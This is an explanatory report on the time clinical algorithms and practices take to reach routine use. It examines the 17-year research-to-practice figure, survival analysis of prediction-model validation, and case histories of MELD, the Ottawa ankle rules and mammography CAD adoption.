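# How long validated clinical algorithms take to reach routine use, and what that says about forecasting AI adoption

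## What is being timed, and where the 17-year figure comes from

A clinical algorithm is a rule, score or software model that turns patient data into a risk, a finding or a recommendation. A doctor can work out some of them from a card, adding up points for age, blood pressure and smoking to get the chance of a heart attack. Others are programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan or warn staff that a patient is getting worse. Researchers publish many algorithms, but far fewer reach routine care, and those that do usually take years.

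People who try to forecast how fast AI will change hospitals, and other institutions where errors can do serious harm, often use the history of clinical algorithms as a guide. Medicine is useful for this because it keeps fairly good records. Regulators date their decisions, insurers count claims, and national surveys record the care patients report receiving. The best-known summary of such records is that research takes 17 years to reach practice. That figure rests on a short calculation from 2000, and judging it requires knowing which events can mark the start and end of the delay.

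### From a published model to routine use

A tool usually starts as a paper in which a team builds an algorithm from the records of past patients and reports how well it does on those patients. External validation then tests the algorithm's accuracy on patients, places or periods that were not used to build it, because a model that learned patterns specific to one hospital can do badly in another. An impact assessment studies whether using the algorithm changes care or patient outcomes, since even an accurate warning does not change them if the nurse already knew or nobody has time to act on it.

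The commercial and administrative steps come next. Clearance is permission from a regulator, in the US the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to sell a device, including software. Payment is a separate matter. American doctors claim for a service under a billing code (a CPT code), and a tool without one has to justify its cost some other way. The number of claims under a code is also a measure of use. After that, a hospital has to buy the software, connect it to its scanners and patient records, and train people.

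Adoption is a clinician's or organisation's decision to start using a tool. Diffusion is the spread of use through a population of clinicians, hospitals or patients, and it can stay low long after many hospitals have signed contracts. Routine use means use in at least half of eligible cases.

Few tools go through all these stages in order. A company can sell a cleared product before anyone has assessed its impact, and a score calculated by hand can skip clearance and payment.

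A lag is the time between two named events, and its length depends heavily on which two. Take an invented program that spots hip fractures on X-rays:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The developers publish the algorithm |
| 2008 | Another group validates it at other hospitals |
| 2012 | A trial shows that patients get surgery sooner |
| 2013 | The FDA clears it |
| 2017 | It gets a billing code |
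| 2018 | The first hospital outside the research group buys it |
| 2022 | Half of hospitals have installed it |
| 2026 | Hospitals use it on half of eligible patients |

The lag to routine use is 22 years from the first paper, 14 from the trial and 13 from clearance. The company's sales team could accurately report five years by counting from clearance to the first purchase. Counting hospitals instead of patients moves the end point to 2022, nine years after clearance, which is also accurate.

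### Base rates and unfinished cases

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of past cases. If 3 of 20 cleared tools reached routine use within ten years, the base rate is 15 per cent. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and someone has to choose it. The hip-fracture program could be grouped with all cleared medical software, with radiology software, or with everything new that doctors have had to adopt, including vaccines and pills. Each class may give a different base rate.

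Censoring occurs when observation ends before the event has happened, so only a minimum waiting time is known. Someone who checked on the invented program in 2020 could say only that its lag from clearance to routine use was more than seven years.

Leaving out unfinished cases makes past adoption look faster than it was. Suppose the FDA clears ten tools in one year, and ten years later four have reached routine use, after 5, 6, 8 and 9 years. Those four took 7 years on average. The other six have already waited ten years, and some will never reach routine use, so the typical tool in the set takes more than ten years if it gets there at all. The standard remedy is survival analysis, a method from studies of patient survival, which counts each unfinished case as "still waiting" for as long as it was observed.

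### How Balas and Boren got 17 years

In *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), Balas and Boren wrote that research evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. They divided the process into stages and took the length of each from a different source. *Making research relevant* (Green, 2008) describes these stages. A manuscript takes about half a year from submission to acceptance, about another half year to reach print, and less than half a year to enter the bibliographic databases. It takes another 6 to 13 years for reviews, guidelines and textbooks to include the finding, and another 9 or so for doctors to act on it. Using the low end of the 6-to-13 range, the stages add up to roughly 17 years.

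Unlike the other stages, the 9-year stage was calculated rather than measured. Balas and Boren took nine procedures, each with a landmark trial and a figure for current use, and divided the current rate of use by the years since the trial. The average gain was 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that rate a procedure would take 15.6 years to go from zero to 50 per cent use. They subtracted 6.3 years, their minimum for evidence to reach reviews and textbooks, and took the remaining 9.3 years as the time for putting evidence into practice.

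The table lists their nine procedures. The last two columns apply their method to each one, taking the date of each usage figure from the source they cite for it.

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Use at last count | Points gained per year | Years to 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45 |
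| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28 |
| Diabetic eye exam | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 21 |
| Beta blockers after heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 11 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8 |
| Stool blood test for bowel cancer | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 18 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 13 |

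Five of the nine had not reached 50 per cent when the count was made, so their waits are straight-line projections, ranging from 8 to 45 years. The average also depends on the order of the calculation. Averaging the nine speeds and then dividing 50 per cent by the result gives 15.6 years, while working out the nine waits first and averaging those gives about 20.

The best-known correction to the figure concerns the stage estimated at 6 to 13 years. Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) objected in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* that Balas and Boren had added up single studies of different phases and used only the bottom of that range. They wrote that the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years.

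The objection to the method is sound, but the 23-year figure is doubtful because it treats the last 9.3 years as a measurement. They were calculated by subtracting the time for reviews and textbooks from the 15.6 years derived from the nine procedures. If reviews and textbooks take 13 years instead of 6, the last stage shrinks to a little over two years and the total doesn't change. The 17-year figure is based on those 15.6 years plus about a year for getting a manuscript accepted and printed.

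The related claim that only 14 per cent of original research ever benefits patients comes from the same chain. Green lists the losses: about 17 per cent of studies are never submitted to a journal, journals reject 46 per cent of the rest, poor indexing hides 35 per cent of those published, and half of the remainder are left out of reviews and guidelines. That leaves about one study in seven. The figure is a share of studies, and Green notes that most of the unsubmitted ones had negative results, so it can't be used to work out what share of effective treatments patients never get.

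Even so, the US Institute of Medicine repeated the figure within a year, as "about 15 to 20 years", in *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), its report on American health care. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) found 2,237 citations of Balas and Boren in PubMed by April 2025. It reviewed the 135 English-language citing articles from 2024 and early 2025, and found that 77 repeated the 17-year gap and another 28 cited Balas and Boren for the general point that implementation takes too long.

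### Other clocks, other answers

Slote Morris and colleagues tried to pool what was known about such lags but mostly couldn't, because few of the 23 papers they found were comparable. Some measured the time from ethics approval to publication, others from publication to guideline, and others from a drug's synthesis to its approval. Only Balas and Boren used implementation in practice as the end point.

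The delay varied widely within single fields. In newborn care, researchers had traced five advances back through four generations of cited papers and found that the process took 13 years for artificial surfactant, which keeps premature lungs open, and 21 for intravenous feeding. Another group found a median of 8 years between a paper and the British guideline that cited it, with a range from 0 to 49. Doctors can also adopt a treatment before there is good evidence for it, as when they gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients for 25 years with no proof that it worked.

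The review also found two more estimates of 17 years, each measured between different start and end points. One came from the newborn-care work, and the other, the top of a range, was the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. Slote Morris and colleagues suspect that the estimates agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories reach back only so far, which limits how long a lag can be measured. The choice of lag affects budgets. In a British calculation of the return on heart research, the part due to better health was 9 per cent a year with a 17-year lag, 13 per cent with a 10-year lag and 6 per cent with a 25-year lag.

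*How long does biomedical research take* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) tries to measure the time better by replacing a single sequence of stages with overlapping tracks, including discovery research, human trials, research reviews, policy and clinical practice. It counts a stage as over when work on the next one starts. In Britain, for example, a community study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery that can burst, began in 1984 and reported in 1991. The first large randomised trial began in 1989, so the stage counts as five years instead of seven.

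They also chose 11 events to put dates on, such as regulatory approval, first use in ordinary patients and a decision to pay. The last of the 11 is when an intervention becomes standard practice, and their only note beside it is that this "will vary by intervention".

In Hanney and colleagues' seven case studies, getting from discovery to implementation in Britain took between 18 and 54 years. The 54 years run from the first evidence linking smoking to ill health to a wide ban on tobacco advertising; counting only to the television ban gives 26. All seven totals exceed 17 years even though the count stopped when a national roll-out began, well before half of patients benefited. The totals are longer because the researchers started counting when someone first picked out the intervention for testing. The time from the first policy statement to the roll-out is more relevant to adoption. It was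 zero for both drugs in the set, amlodipine for blood pressure and olanzapine for psychosis. For cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, it was ten years in depression and eight in schizophrenia, and the health service was short of trained therapists. Hanney and colleagues acknowledge that seven cases can't settle much, but the shortage is an obvious explanation for the difference.

They proposed keeping the word "lag" for delays that serve no purpose, because some of the time is needed to find out whether a treatment is safe. The neutral sense, any interval between two events, is more common and more useful for measurement.

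### Have the lags shortened?

Several later estimates are close to 17 years, but the way they were calculated makes them weak confirmation. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research*, from 2014, estimated 15 years between the award of a grant and better health. Eight of those years are the mean age of the papers that cancer guidelines cite, and about 7 are an allowance for the time before publication and after the guideline, made in the same way as in a 2008 report. *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research*, from 2018, used the same method and got 16 years, by adding 9 and 7.

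Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, offer a firmer test because they looked up when use of five cancer-control measures passed 50 per cent. This took an average of 15 years from the landmark study. Doctors' advice to quit smoking took 13 years, HPV vaccination 14, bowel-cancer screening 15 and mammography 21. The fifth measure, testing for the HPV virus alongside the usual smear, had no national figures, so they relied on two regional studies. Half of smokers who saw a doctor were already being advised to quit four years before the first American guideline recommended giving that advice.

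Mammography appears in both lists. At the pace in Balas and Boren's data, it would take 11 years to reach half of women, while Khan and colleagues' figure is 21. Both put the halfway mark at about 1992, but they started from different reports of the same trial. Balas and Boren counted from a 1982 paper with long-term results, and Khan and colleagues counted from the first report in 1971. Use did not grow at a steady rate, as it stood at 30 per cent in 1987, passed 50 per cent in 1992 and levelled off from 1998.

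The 15-year figure is probably a little too short because of censoring, since Khan and colleagues counted only measures that had already reached wide use. They left out lung-cancer screening because its guidelines were new and uptake was below 5 per cent in the available data. They also left out cancer treatments because the evidence changed too quickly to follow any one practice up to 50 per cent uptake.

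The step from trial publication to guideline recommendation seems to have become much shorter, at least for German cancer guidelines. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, from 2025, covers 22 new interventions that entered those guidelines between 2022 and 2024. Recommendations based on a phase III trial, the large final test of a treatment, came an average of 1.7 years after the trial's publication, compared with the 6 to 13 years in the old chain. That average covers only the time to a recommendation, and it excludes treatments that never entered a guideline.

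*Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach* (Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to re-estimate the delay by applying survival methods to 159 reports of trials of anaemia drugs in kidney disease. It has no results yet. It will also measure time only until a trial report reaches a guideline, and the researchers point out that every report in the sample is already known to have reached one, so this first run will contain no unfinished cases.

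### What carries over to software

All of these estimates concern vaccines, drugs, screening, check-ups and therapies, and none of them measures how long software takes to reach routine use. But a program that reads scans has to be accepted by the same hospitals, insurers and busy doctors, which is a decent reason to take the older cases seriously. They support the rough claim that a practice with good trials and official backing can easily need ten to twenty years to reach half of the people it would help.

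Thomson and colleagues object, fairly, that evidence from 2000 predates smartphones, social media and most of today's methods for managing change in health systems. But three of Khan and colleagues' five measures passed the halfway mark after 2005, and they took 14 or 15 years. Five cases is a small sample, but it gives no sign that the time has fallen to two or three years.

The 17-year figure is an average of projected waits that range from 8 to 45 years, so someone who learns that a tool is five years past its trial can't conclude that it has twelve to go. Nor is 17 years a minimum. Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020), in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, used their tracks to ask how a vaccine might take 17 months, and Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine that December.

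The start date is harder to set for software. Balas and Boren counted from a landmark trial showing that a procedure helps patients. A company may get an algorithm cleared and sell it on evidence of accuracy alone, and if no impact assessment follows, there is no equivalent start date. Counting from clearance solves this but leaves out the years of research before it, so a ten-year lag from clearance doesn't show that software spreads faster than a procedure that took 17 years.

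The product also changes during testing. According to *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* (2013), a randomised trial takes about five and a half years from enrolling its first patient to publication, and seven or more from the grant application. A drug stays the same molecule over that time, but a program may have gone through several versions, in which case the trial describes one the vendor no longer sells.

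Hanney and colleagues' contrast between pills and therapy applies to the last stage, from official approval to ordinary use. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so one that a hospital can switch on and leave running in the background is more like the two drugs. If nurses have to answer new alerts, or a clinic has to hire someone to work a camera, the program is more like therapy, and the supply of trained people determines how fast it spreads.

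Nearly all of these figures leave out failures. Balas and Boren, like Khan and colleagues, timed only procedures that experts already recommended and that were used enough for somebody to track them. A base rate for clinical algorithms has to start from a full list of the tools that researchers built or regulators cleared, including those that nobody used.

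## Risk scores and prediction rules: how many are ever tested or used

Nobody keeps a full list of clinical algorithms, but researchers have estimated the number of clinical prediction models, which are one large family of them. These models combine facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and blood results, into a probability that the patient has or will develop a disease. Most of the risk scores that doctors know by name first appeared in a journal, so published papers are a reasonable place to start counting.

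### How many models there are

*Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), by a team based mainly at Maastricht University, estimated the number of such papers by sampling. A very broad search of two medical databases for 1995 to 2020 found 5.7 million papers. The team drew 410 at random from each year, 10,660 in all. Of these, 109 built a new model with regression, the standard statistical technique for weighting each patient fact, and 113 built one with other methods, including machine learning. The team then scaled up each year's share to all of that year's papers.

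The estimate was about 83,000 papers with regression models (95 per cent confidence interval 65,000 to 100,000) and about 148,000 papers with models of any kind. Extending the trend to cover 1950 to 2024 raises the total to about 248,000, which is probably too low because the search terms date from before the boom in machine learning.

Many prediction-model studies go unpublished. White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published*, looked at 928 such studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of planned studies, and found published results for 137, or 15 per cent. About half had been registered only since 2020, so many had not had time to finish. Allowing for that, they estimated the chance of publication within ten years at about 27 per cent. The register covers a tiny and perhaps unusual part of the field, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

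### Following 109 models after publication

Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, followed up the 109 regression papers from the sample. In February 2022 they collected the 5,821 publications that cited any of the 109 and searched them for external validations and impact assessments.

Researchers later externally validated the models from 18 of the papers, or 17 per cent. For eight of the 18, every validation team included an author of the original paper. Of the 66 validation articles the search found, 25 were about a single model.

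The 17 per cent is hard to interpret because a model published in 1995 had 27 years to be validated, while one published in late 2020 had little more than one. Arshi and colleagues therefore used the Kaplan-Meier method, the most common form of survival analysis. Each time an event such as a validation occurs, the method calculates what share of the models still under observation get past that point without the event. Multiplying these shares together up to a given time gives the chance that a model has not had the event by then.

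In an invented example of ten models, one is first validated after two years and another after four. Four more were published only three years before the search, so their follow-up ends at three years. The other four go five years without validation.

| Years since publication | Models still under observation | What happens | Share getting past this point | Chance of still being unvalidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
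| 2 | 10 | One validated | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9 | Follow-up ends for four | 9/9 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 5 | One validated | 4/5 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 4 | Nothing | 4/4 | 0.72 |

The five-year probability of validation is 1 minus 0.72, or 0.28. Dividing two validations by ten models gives 0.20, but that counts the four recent models as having already gone five years without validation. Leaving those four out gives two out of six, or 0.33, but that omits the three years they went without validation.

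The method assumes that models whose follow-up ends early would have done as well as those still under observation. That assumption would be wrong if newer models were less likely to be noticed. Arshi and colleagues found similar rates for models published before and after 2010, although the sample is too small to rule out a large difference.

The 109 real models had a 0.13 probability of external validation within five years (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.19) and 0.16 within ten (0.08 to 0.23). Models that are validated therefore tend to be validated early. By these estimates, a model still not validated after five years has only about a 3 per cent chance of being validated in the next five.

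Impact assessment was rarer still. Only one of the 109 papers had a model whose effect on care anyone had studied. Two articles, published six and eight years after the paper, compared patients before and after the model's introduction, and both reported a benefit. The probability of an impact assessment within ten years was 0.01, with an interval from 0 to 0.04. If the same share holds for all 83,000 regression papers, fewer than a thousand have led to an impact assessment, though the upper end of the interval would give about 3,300.

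These figures could be too low. In past tests, citation searches of the two databases have missed between 46 and 80 per cent of relevant studies, and hospitals may check a model without publishing the result. But even if the search missed four out of five impact assessments, the ten-year figure for impact assessment would rise to only about 5 per cent. The ten-year validation rate is less certain, because an earlier study by Siontis and colleagues put it at 38 per cent for 127 models from before 2010. Those models were a selected group, while Arshi and colleagues sampled at random, so the choice of models may explain much of the difference.

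Only 37 of the 109 papers gave the complete formula for their model. Papers that presented their model in a usable form (a formula, chart or points score) were later validated at about four times the rate of the others. The usable form may not cause all of that difference, because teams that want others to use their model may be more likely to publish it that way.

### Use without testing

Arshi and colleagues also emailed each paper's authors, for all 109 papers, to ask whether clinicians had ever used the model consistently, outside research, on the patients it was meant for. They received replies about 34 papers, and 17 of those replies reported clinical use, at a median of five sites. The middle half of the answers ranged from one site to 347, so a few models had spread widely while many were used at only a few sites.

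Only 4 of the 17 models in use had an external validation after publication, and none had an impact assessment, so models can come into use without such testing. The sepsis warning model that the records company Epic supplied to American hospitals is a later and much larger example.

The 50 per cent figure is almost certainly too high for all models. The response rate was 31 per cent, and authors whose models were in use had more reason to reply. If none of the 75 papers without replies led to clinical use, the share would be 17 out of 109, or 16 per cent. The true figure probably lies between the two, and may be nearer the lower one. Arshi and colleagues found that papers with and without replies were similar in quality, accuracy and validation, but that doesn't show their models were used equally often.

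The replies may also overstate use. An author may not know how far a model has spread, or may exaggerate it, and the question covered past as well as current use. It also set no minimum number of patients, so use at a single clinic where the inventor works could count. The survey did not measure routine use, and a median of five sites falls far short of it. A forecast for a new model therefore needs to include the chance that it comes into use at all, as well as the time that takes if it does.

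### A liver score that became compulsory

A few models go from paper to general use almost at once. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, estimates how likely a patient with advanced liver disease is to die within three months. It uses blood levels of bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails, and creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys do, along with the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Kamath and Kim (2007), in *The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD)*, give the formula:

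MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A patient with a creatinine of 2, a bilirubin of 3 (both in milligrams per decilitre) and an INR of 1.5 scores 6.6 + 4.2 + 4.5 + 6.4, or about 22, on a scale from 6 to 40.

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic published the original version in 2000 to predict survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the liver's veins. In *A model to predict survival in patients with end-stage liver disease* (2001), they tested it on four other groups of patients. Its c-statistic, the chance that the one with the higher score of two patients dies sooner, ranged from 0.78 to 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

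The American transplant system needed such a score. Nearly 20,000 people were waiting for a liver, and the rules sorted those with chronic disease into only three groups, so waiting time mostly decided who got one. *Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation* (Sandhu and Goldberg, 2025) describes how doctors listed some patients too early to build up waiting time. Under an earlier system that favoured patients in intensive care, some centres had set up intensive care units to get their patients priority. The Institute of Medicine advised using objective medical criteria and giving less weight to waiting time.

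The board of the national transplant network approved MELD in November 2001, and the new ranking took effect on 27 February 2002, one year after the validation paper and two years after the original model. Kamath and Kim write that they changed the M in MELD from "Mayo" to "Model" because they thought it would help if the score did not seem to belong to one institution.

The evidence for MELD in 2001 was about its accuracy. *Model for end-stage liver disease (MELD) and allocation of donor livers* (2003), which compared the scores directly on the waiting list, appeared 11 months after the switch to MELD. It reported a c-statistic of 0.83 for MELD, against 0.76 for the score behind the old groups. Deaths on the waiting list fell from 2,046 in 2001 to 1,364 in 2005, according to Kamath and Kim. The supply of livers grew by about a tenth over the same years, which explains part of the fall. Deaths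 did not fall among patients with sudden liver failure, whom the network does not rank by MELD, which makes it more likely that MELD also contributed.

MELD was adopted unusually quickly, even for this network. The table combines dates from *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) with dates from the *Liver Timeline* by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network.

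| Score | Published | In use for US allocation | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-Turcotte-Pugh (liver) | 1973 | 1996 | 23 |
| MELD | 2001 | 2002 | 1 |
| MELD with sodium added | 2008 | 2016 | 8 |
| Kidney Donor Risk Index | 2009 | 2014 | 5 |
| MELD 3.0 | 2021 | 2023 | 2 |

Dale and colleagues date the sodium version to 2014, when the board approved it, but it came into force more than a year later. A central body can make everyone start using a score at the same time, but it may take many years to decide to do so.

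The table also includes only scores that were adopted. Dale and colleagues describe one that was not, a 2018 machine-learning model called OPOM. In a simulation of the waiting list, OPOM led to fewer deaths than MELD. The network later chose MELD 3.0, whose formula is easier to check and understand. No one outside the team that built OPOM had validated it.

### An ankle rule that spread unevenly

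The Ottawa ankle rules had, if anything, better evidence than MELD. Most people who come to hospital with a twisted ankle get an X-ray, but *Traumatic Ankle Injuries in the Emergency Department* reports that fewer than 15 per cent of these X-rays show a fracture. Under the rules, a patient needs an ankle X-ray only if certain points on the ankle bones hurt when pressed, or if the patient could not walk four steps right after the injury and still cannot in the emergency department. Canadian researchers published the rules in 1992 and validated them on new patients the next year. The rules catch about 99 per cent of fractures.

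The Ottawa ankle rules also passed an impact assessment, which very few models get. In *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, from 1995, researchers taught the rules to more than 200 physicians at eight Canadian hospitals and compared 12,777 patients from the years before and after the training. Ankle X-ray use fell at all eight hospitals.

Graham, Stiell and colleagues (2001) surveyed emergency physicians in five countries by post for *Awareness and use of the Ottawa ankle and knee rules*. They wrote to random samples of 500 members of the professional societies in the US, Canada, Britain and Spain, and to all 1,350 members of the French-speaking society in France. The overall response rate was 57 per cent. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023), a review of 39 studies,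 lists the results by country.

| Country | Aware of the rules | Report using them always or most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (median of three surveys) | 99% | 82% |
| Britain | 91% | 73% |
| United States | 96% | 31% |
| France | 69% | 31% |
| Spain | 21% | 9% |

Eight years after validation, the rules had reached routine use in Canada and Britain, judging by how many doctors said they used them rather than how many patients they were used on. They were not yet in routine use in the other three countries. Most Spanish doctors had not heard of the rules. Nearly all American doctors had, but two-thirds of them did not use the rules regularly.

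Later estimates of use vary with the method. Kharel and colleagues found a median of 57 per cent across surveys in which clinicians described their own habits. In studies of patient records, the median was 53 per cent where the notes had to mention the rules and 59 per cent where they only had to record the right clinical signs. Results from single studies ranged from 3 per cent, among general practitioners in New Zealand, to above 80 per cent. Self-reports probably overstate use. In a survey of 74 physicians in Riyadh, described in the urgent-care journal JUCM, 70 per cent said they used the rules but only 37 per cent applied them consistently.

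Canadian doctors told Graham and colleagues that they used the rules 89 per cent of the time, but emergency X-rays of feet and ankles in Ontario kept rising by 1 per cent a year from 2001 to 2007. This is another reason to doubt that doctors used the rules as often as they reported, though more injuries could explain some of the rise.

### One decision or thousands

Who had to decide explains much of the difference. In liver transplantation, a single network ranks the candidates for each organ. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Designated transplant program requirements*, a programme must follow the network's rules to receive organs. According to UNOS, the non-profit organisation that has run the network since 1986, Medicare can also suspend payments to programmes that break its conditions. The network's own penalties are weaker, since a hospital that it puts on probation can carry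 on unless the government intervenes. But a surgeon who disliked MELD had no practical way to keep using the old ranking.

Other places switched to MELD in the same way. *The Impact of the Introduction of MELD* dates São Paulo's switch to 15 July 2006, and *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* dates Germany's to 16 December 2006.

Doctors decide whether to X-ray a sprained ankle one patient at a time, usually with nobody checking. Skipping the X-ray saves the hospital or insurer money, but the doctor takes the blame for a missed fracture. In Graham and colleagues' survey, 17 per cent of physicians thought that decision rules raised the risk of a lawsuit, and 15 per cent found them too simplistic. Cameron and Naylor ran an active campaign to spread the ankle rules in the late 1990s. *No impact from active dissemination of the Ottawa Ankle Rules* reports that the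 campaign had no impact, although 69 per cent of the clinicians said they were likely to use the rules.

A mandate can't be the whole explanation, because Canada and Britain got past 70 per cent without one. Canadian doctors had the advantage of a rule developed and tested in their own hospitals, and American doctors had the least favourable view of decision rules. MELD was also easier to adopt because its inputs are routine blood tests, a computer calculates the score, and it replaced a system that was already failing.

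Hospitals can also build a rule into the software that doctors use to order tests. Tajmir, Raja and colleagues tested this at an American urgent care centre in 2012 and 2013 (*Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, 2017). They randomly assigned clinicians to order X-rays as usual or to answer a few questions on screen first. The software then advised against any X-ray that the rules did not support, but clinicians could ignore the advice. Decisions about ankle X-rays followed the rules in 62 per cent of visits without the prompts and 93 per cent with them.

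The trial's results are less reliable than they look. Only 26 clinicians saw eligible patients, and fractures were twice as common in the group with prompts, so the two groups were probably not comparable. That group also had more ankle X-rays (64 per cent of visits, against 49 per cent in the other group). The on-screen answers made it easier to document that a decision followed the rules, which may explain some of the gain.

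Most clinical algorithms have no body like the transplant network that can require their use. Each hospital decides whether to buy the software, and each clinician decides whether to act on it. These algorithms are therefore likely to spread more like the ankle rules than like MELD, unless a payment or a setting in the ordering system makes using them the easy choice.

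## Computer-aided detection in mammography

The United States created such a payment for computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, or breast X-rays. Few clinical algorithms have so complete a record of use, from when hardly any radiologists had the software to when nine in ten digital mammography centres did. As CAD spread, researchers tested it on hundreds of thousands of women, and the largest American comparisons found no gain in accuracy.

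### What the software did and what the FDA had seen

The first system to get clearance was the ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology, a Californian company started in 1993 to sell software from the University of Chicago. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record dates the decision to 26 June 1998, six months after the application.

Mammograms were on film at the time, so a laser scanner turned them into digital images. The program then ran two searches, according to Retson and Eghtedari (2023) in *Expanding Horizons*. One looked for calcifications, tiny flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, and needed at least three bright spots above a set threshold. The other looked for masses, which are larger and often have lines radiating from the centre. The developers had trained the program on only several hundred cases, and it took about six minutes per woman.

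The radiologist first read the film unaided, then switched on the software and looked again at the places it had marked. CAD was therefore an assistive tool, meaning that it advised a clinician who made the decision. Its marks could lead the radiologist to add findings, but *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that radiologists must not drop a finding because the software missed it.

The FDA (1998) estimated that for every 80 cancers American screening found, it missed 20 that were found later. About half of those 20 had visible signs of cancer that the radiologist had overlooked, and the other half looked harmless. In R2's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms, radiologists found almost 88 of every 100 cancers with the software and about 80 without it, a gain that would recover most of the overlooked ones. The agency's advisory panel backed the device unanimously, according to The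 Gray Sheet, a trade newsletter.

Radiologists' daily work is harder than it looks from these numbers, because only about five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. On the most optimistic estimates, CAD would help radiologists find one more cancer per 1,000 women screened, but they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

An early study in ordinary practice was still encouraging. Freer and Ulissey had radiologists at a community breast centre read the mammograms of 12,860 women without the software and then immediately again with it. The radiologists found 41 cancers alone and eight more with the software, an increase of 19.5 per cent. They rejected 97.4 per cent of the software's marks, and the share of women they called back for more tests rose from 6.5 to 7.7 per cent.

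When the ImageChecker went on sale for $179,500, Edward Sickles, head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called it "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist" (Diagnostic Imaging, 1998).

### The payment and the adoption curve

For three years few centres bought it. R2 had 200 systems in place worldwide when the ImageChecker was still the only cleared product, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. About a tenth of American mammography facilities had CAD by 2001, and they used it on less than 5 per cent of the country's screening mammograms.

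In December 2000 Congress passed a law that made Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, pay extra for CAD. According to *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, a summary for device makers, Medicare paid an extra $15 per mammogram from April 2001, then switched to its ordinary fee schedule in 2002, so some accounts date the payment to 2001 and others to 2002.

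There are two explanations of why Congress did this. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the payment to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms for low fees. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, who studied the spread of CAD, instead attributed it to lobbying by manufacturers and to politicians who did not want to seem to deny women a new test. Reporting from the time fits Fenton's account better. AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography* reports that the American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, opposed the law. The college wanted better pay for ordinary mammograms, which many centres performed at a loss, and complained that Congress was letting "corporate interests" decide what was medically appropriate.

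The table lists the main counts of use. The 2001 and 2003 figures come from Health Imaging's report of Fenton's study, and the 2006 figure comes from NEJM Journal Watch's summary of a later study. The 2004 and 2008 figures come from national Medicare claims in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010). *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) cites the 2008 figure.

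| Year | Share of screening mammograms read with CAD | Mammograms counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Medicare, women aged 68 to 89, sample |
| 2003 | 26.9% | Medicare, women aged 68 to 89, sample |
| 2004 | 39% | All in Medicare's fee-for-service scheme |
| 2006 | 60.5% | Medicare, women aged 67 to 89, sample |
| 2008 | 74% | All in Medicare's fee-for-service scheme |
| 2012 | 83% | Women of all ages, research network, digital only |

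The samples differ slightly, but the curve is smooth enough to place the halfway mark at about 2005. Routine use therefore came about seven years after clearance and about four years after the first Medicare payment. Balas and Boren's method can't be used to calculate the lag, because no landmark trial had shown that CAD helped patients.

Several published figures appear to contradict this curve. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a research network that pools records from regional mammography registries, also reports a figure of 5 per cent, but for 2003. That figure includes only digital mammograms with CAD, and most mammograms were still on film then. Reading it as total CAD use starts the curve two years late.

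Masud and colleagues also list a study that found only 33.1 per cent use in 2008 and 2009, again among women on Medicare. The most likely explanation is that this is a percentage of all the women in the sample, including those who had no mammogram. If about 45 per cent of the women in the sample were screened, the result agrees with the 74 per cent from claims.

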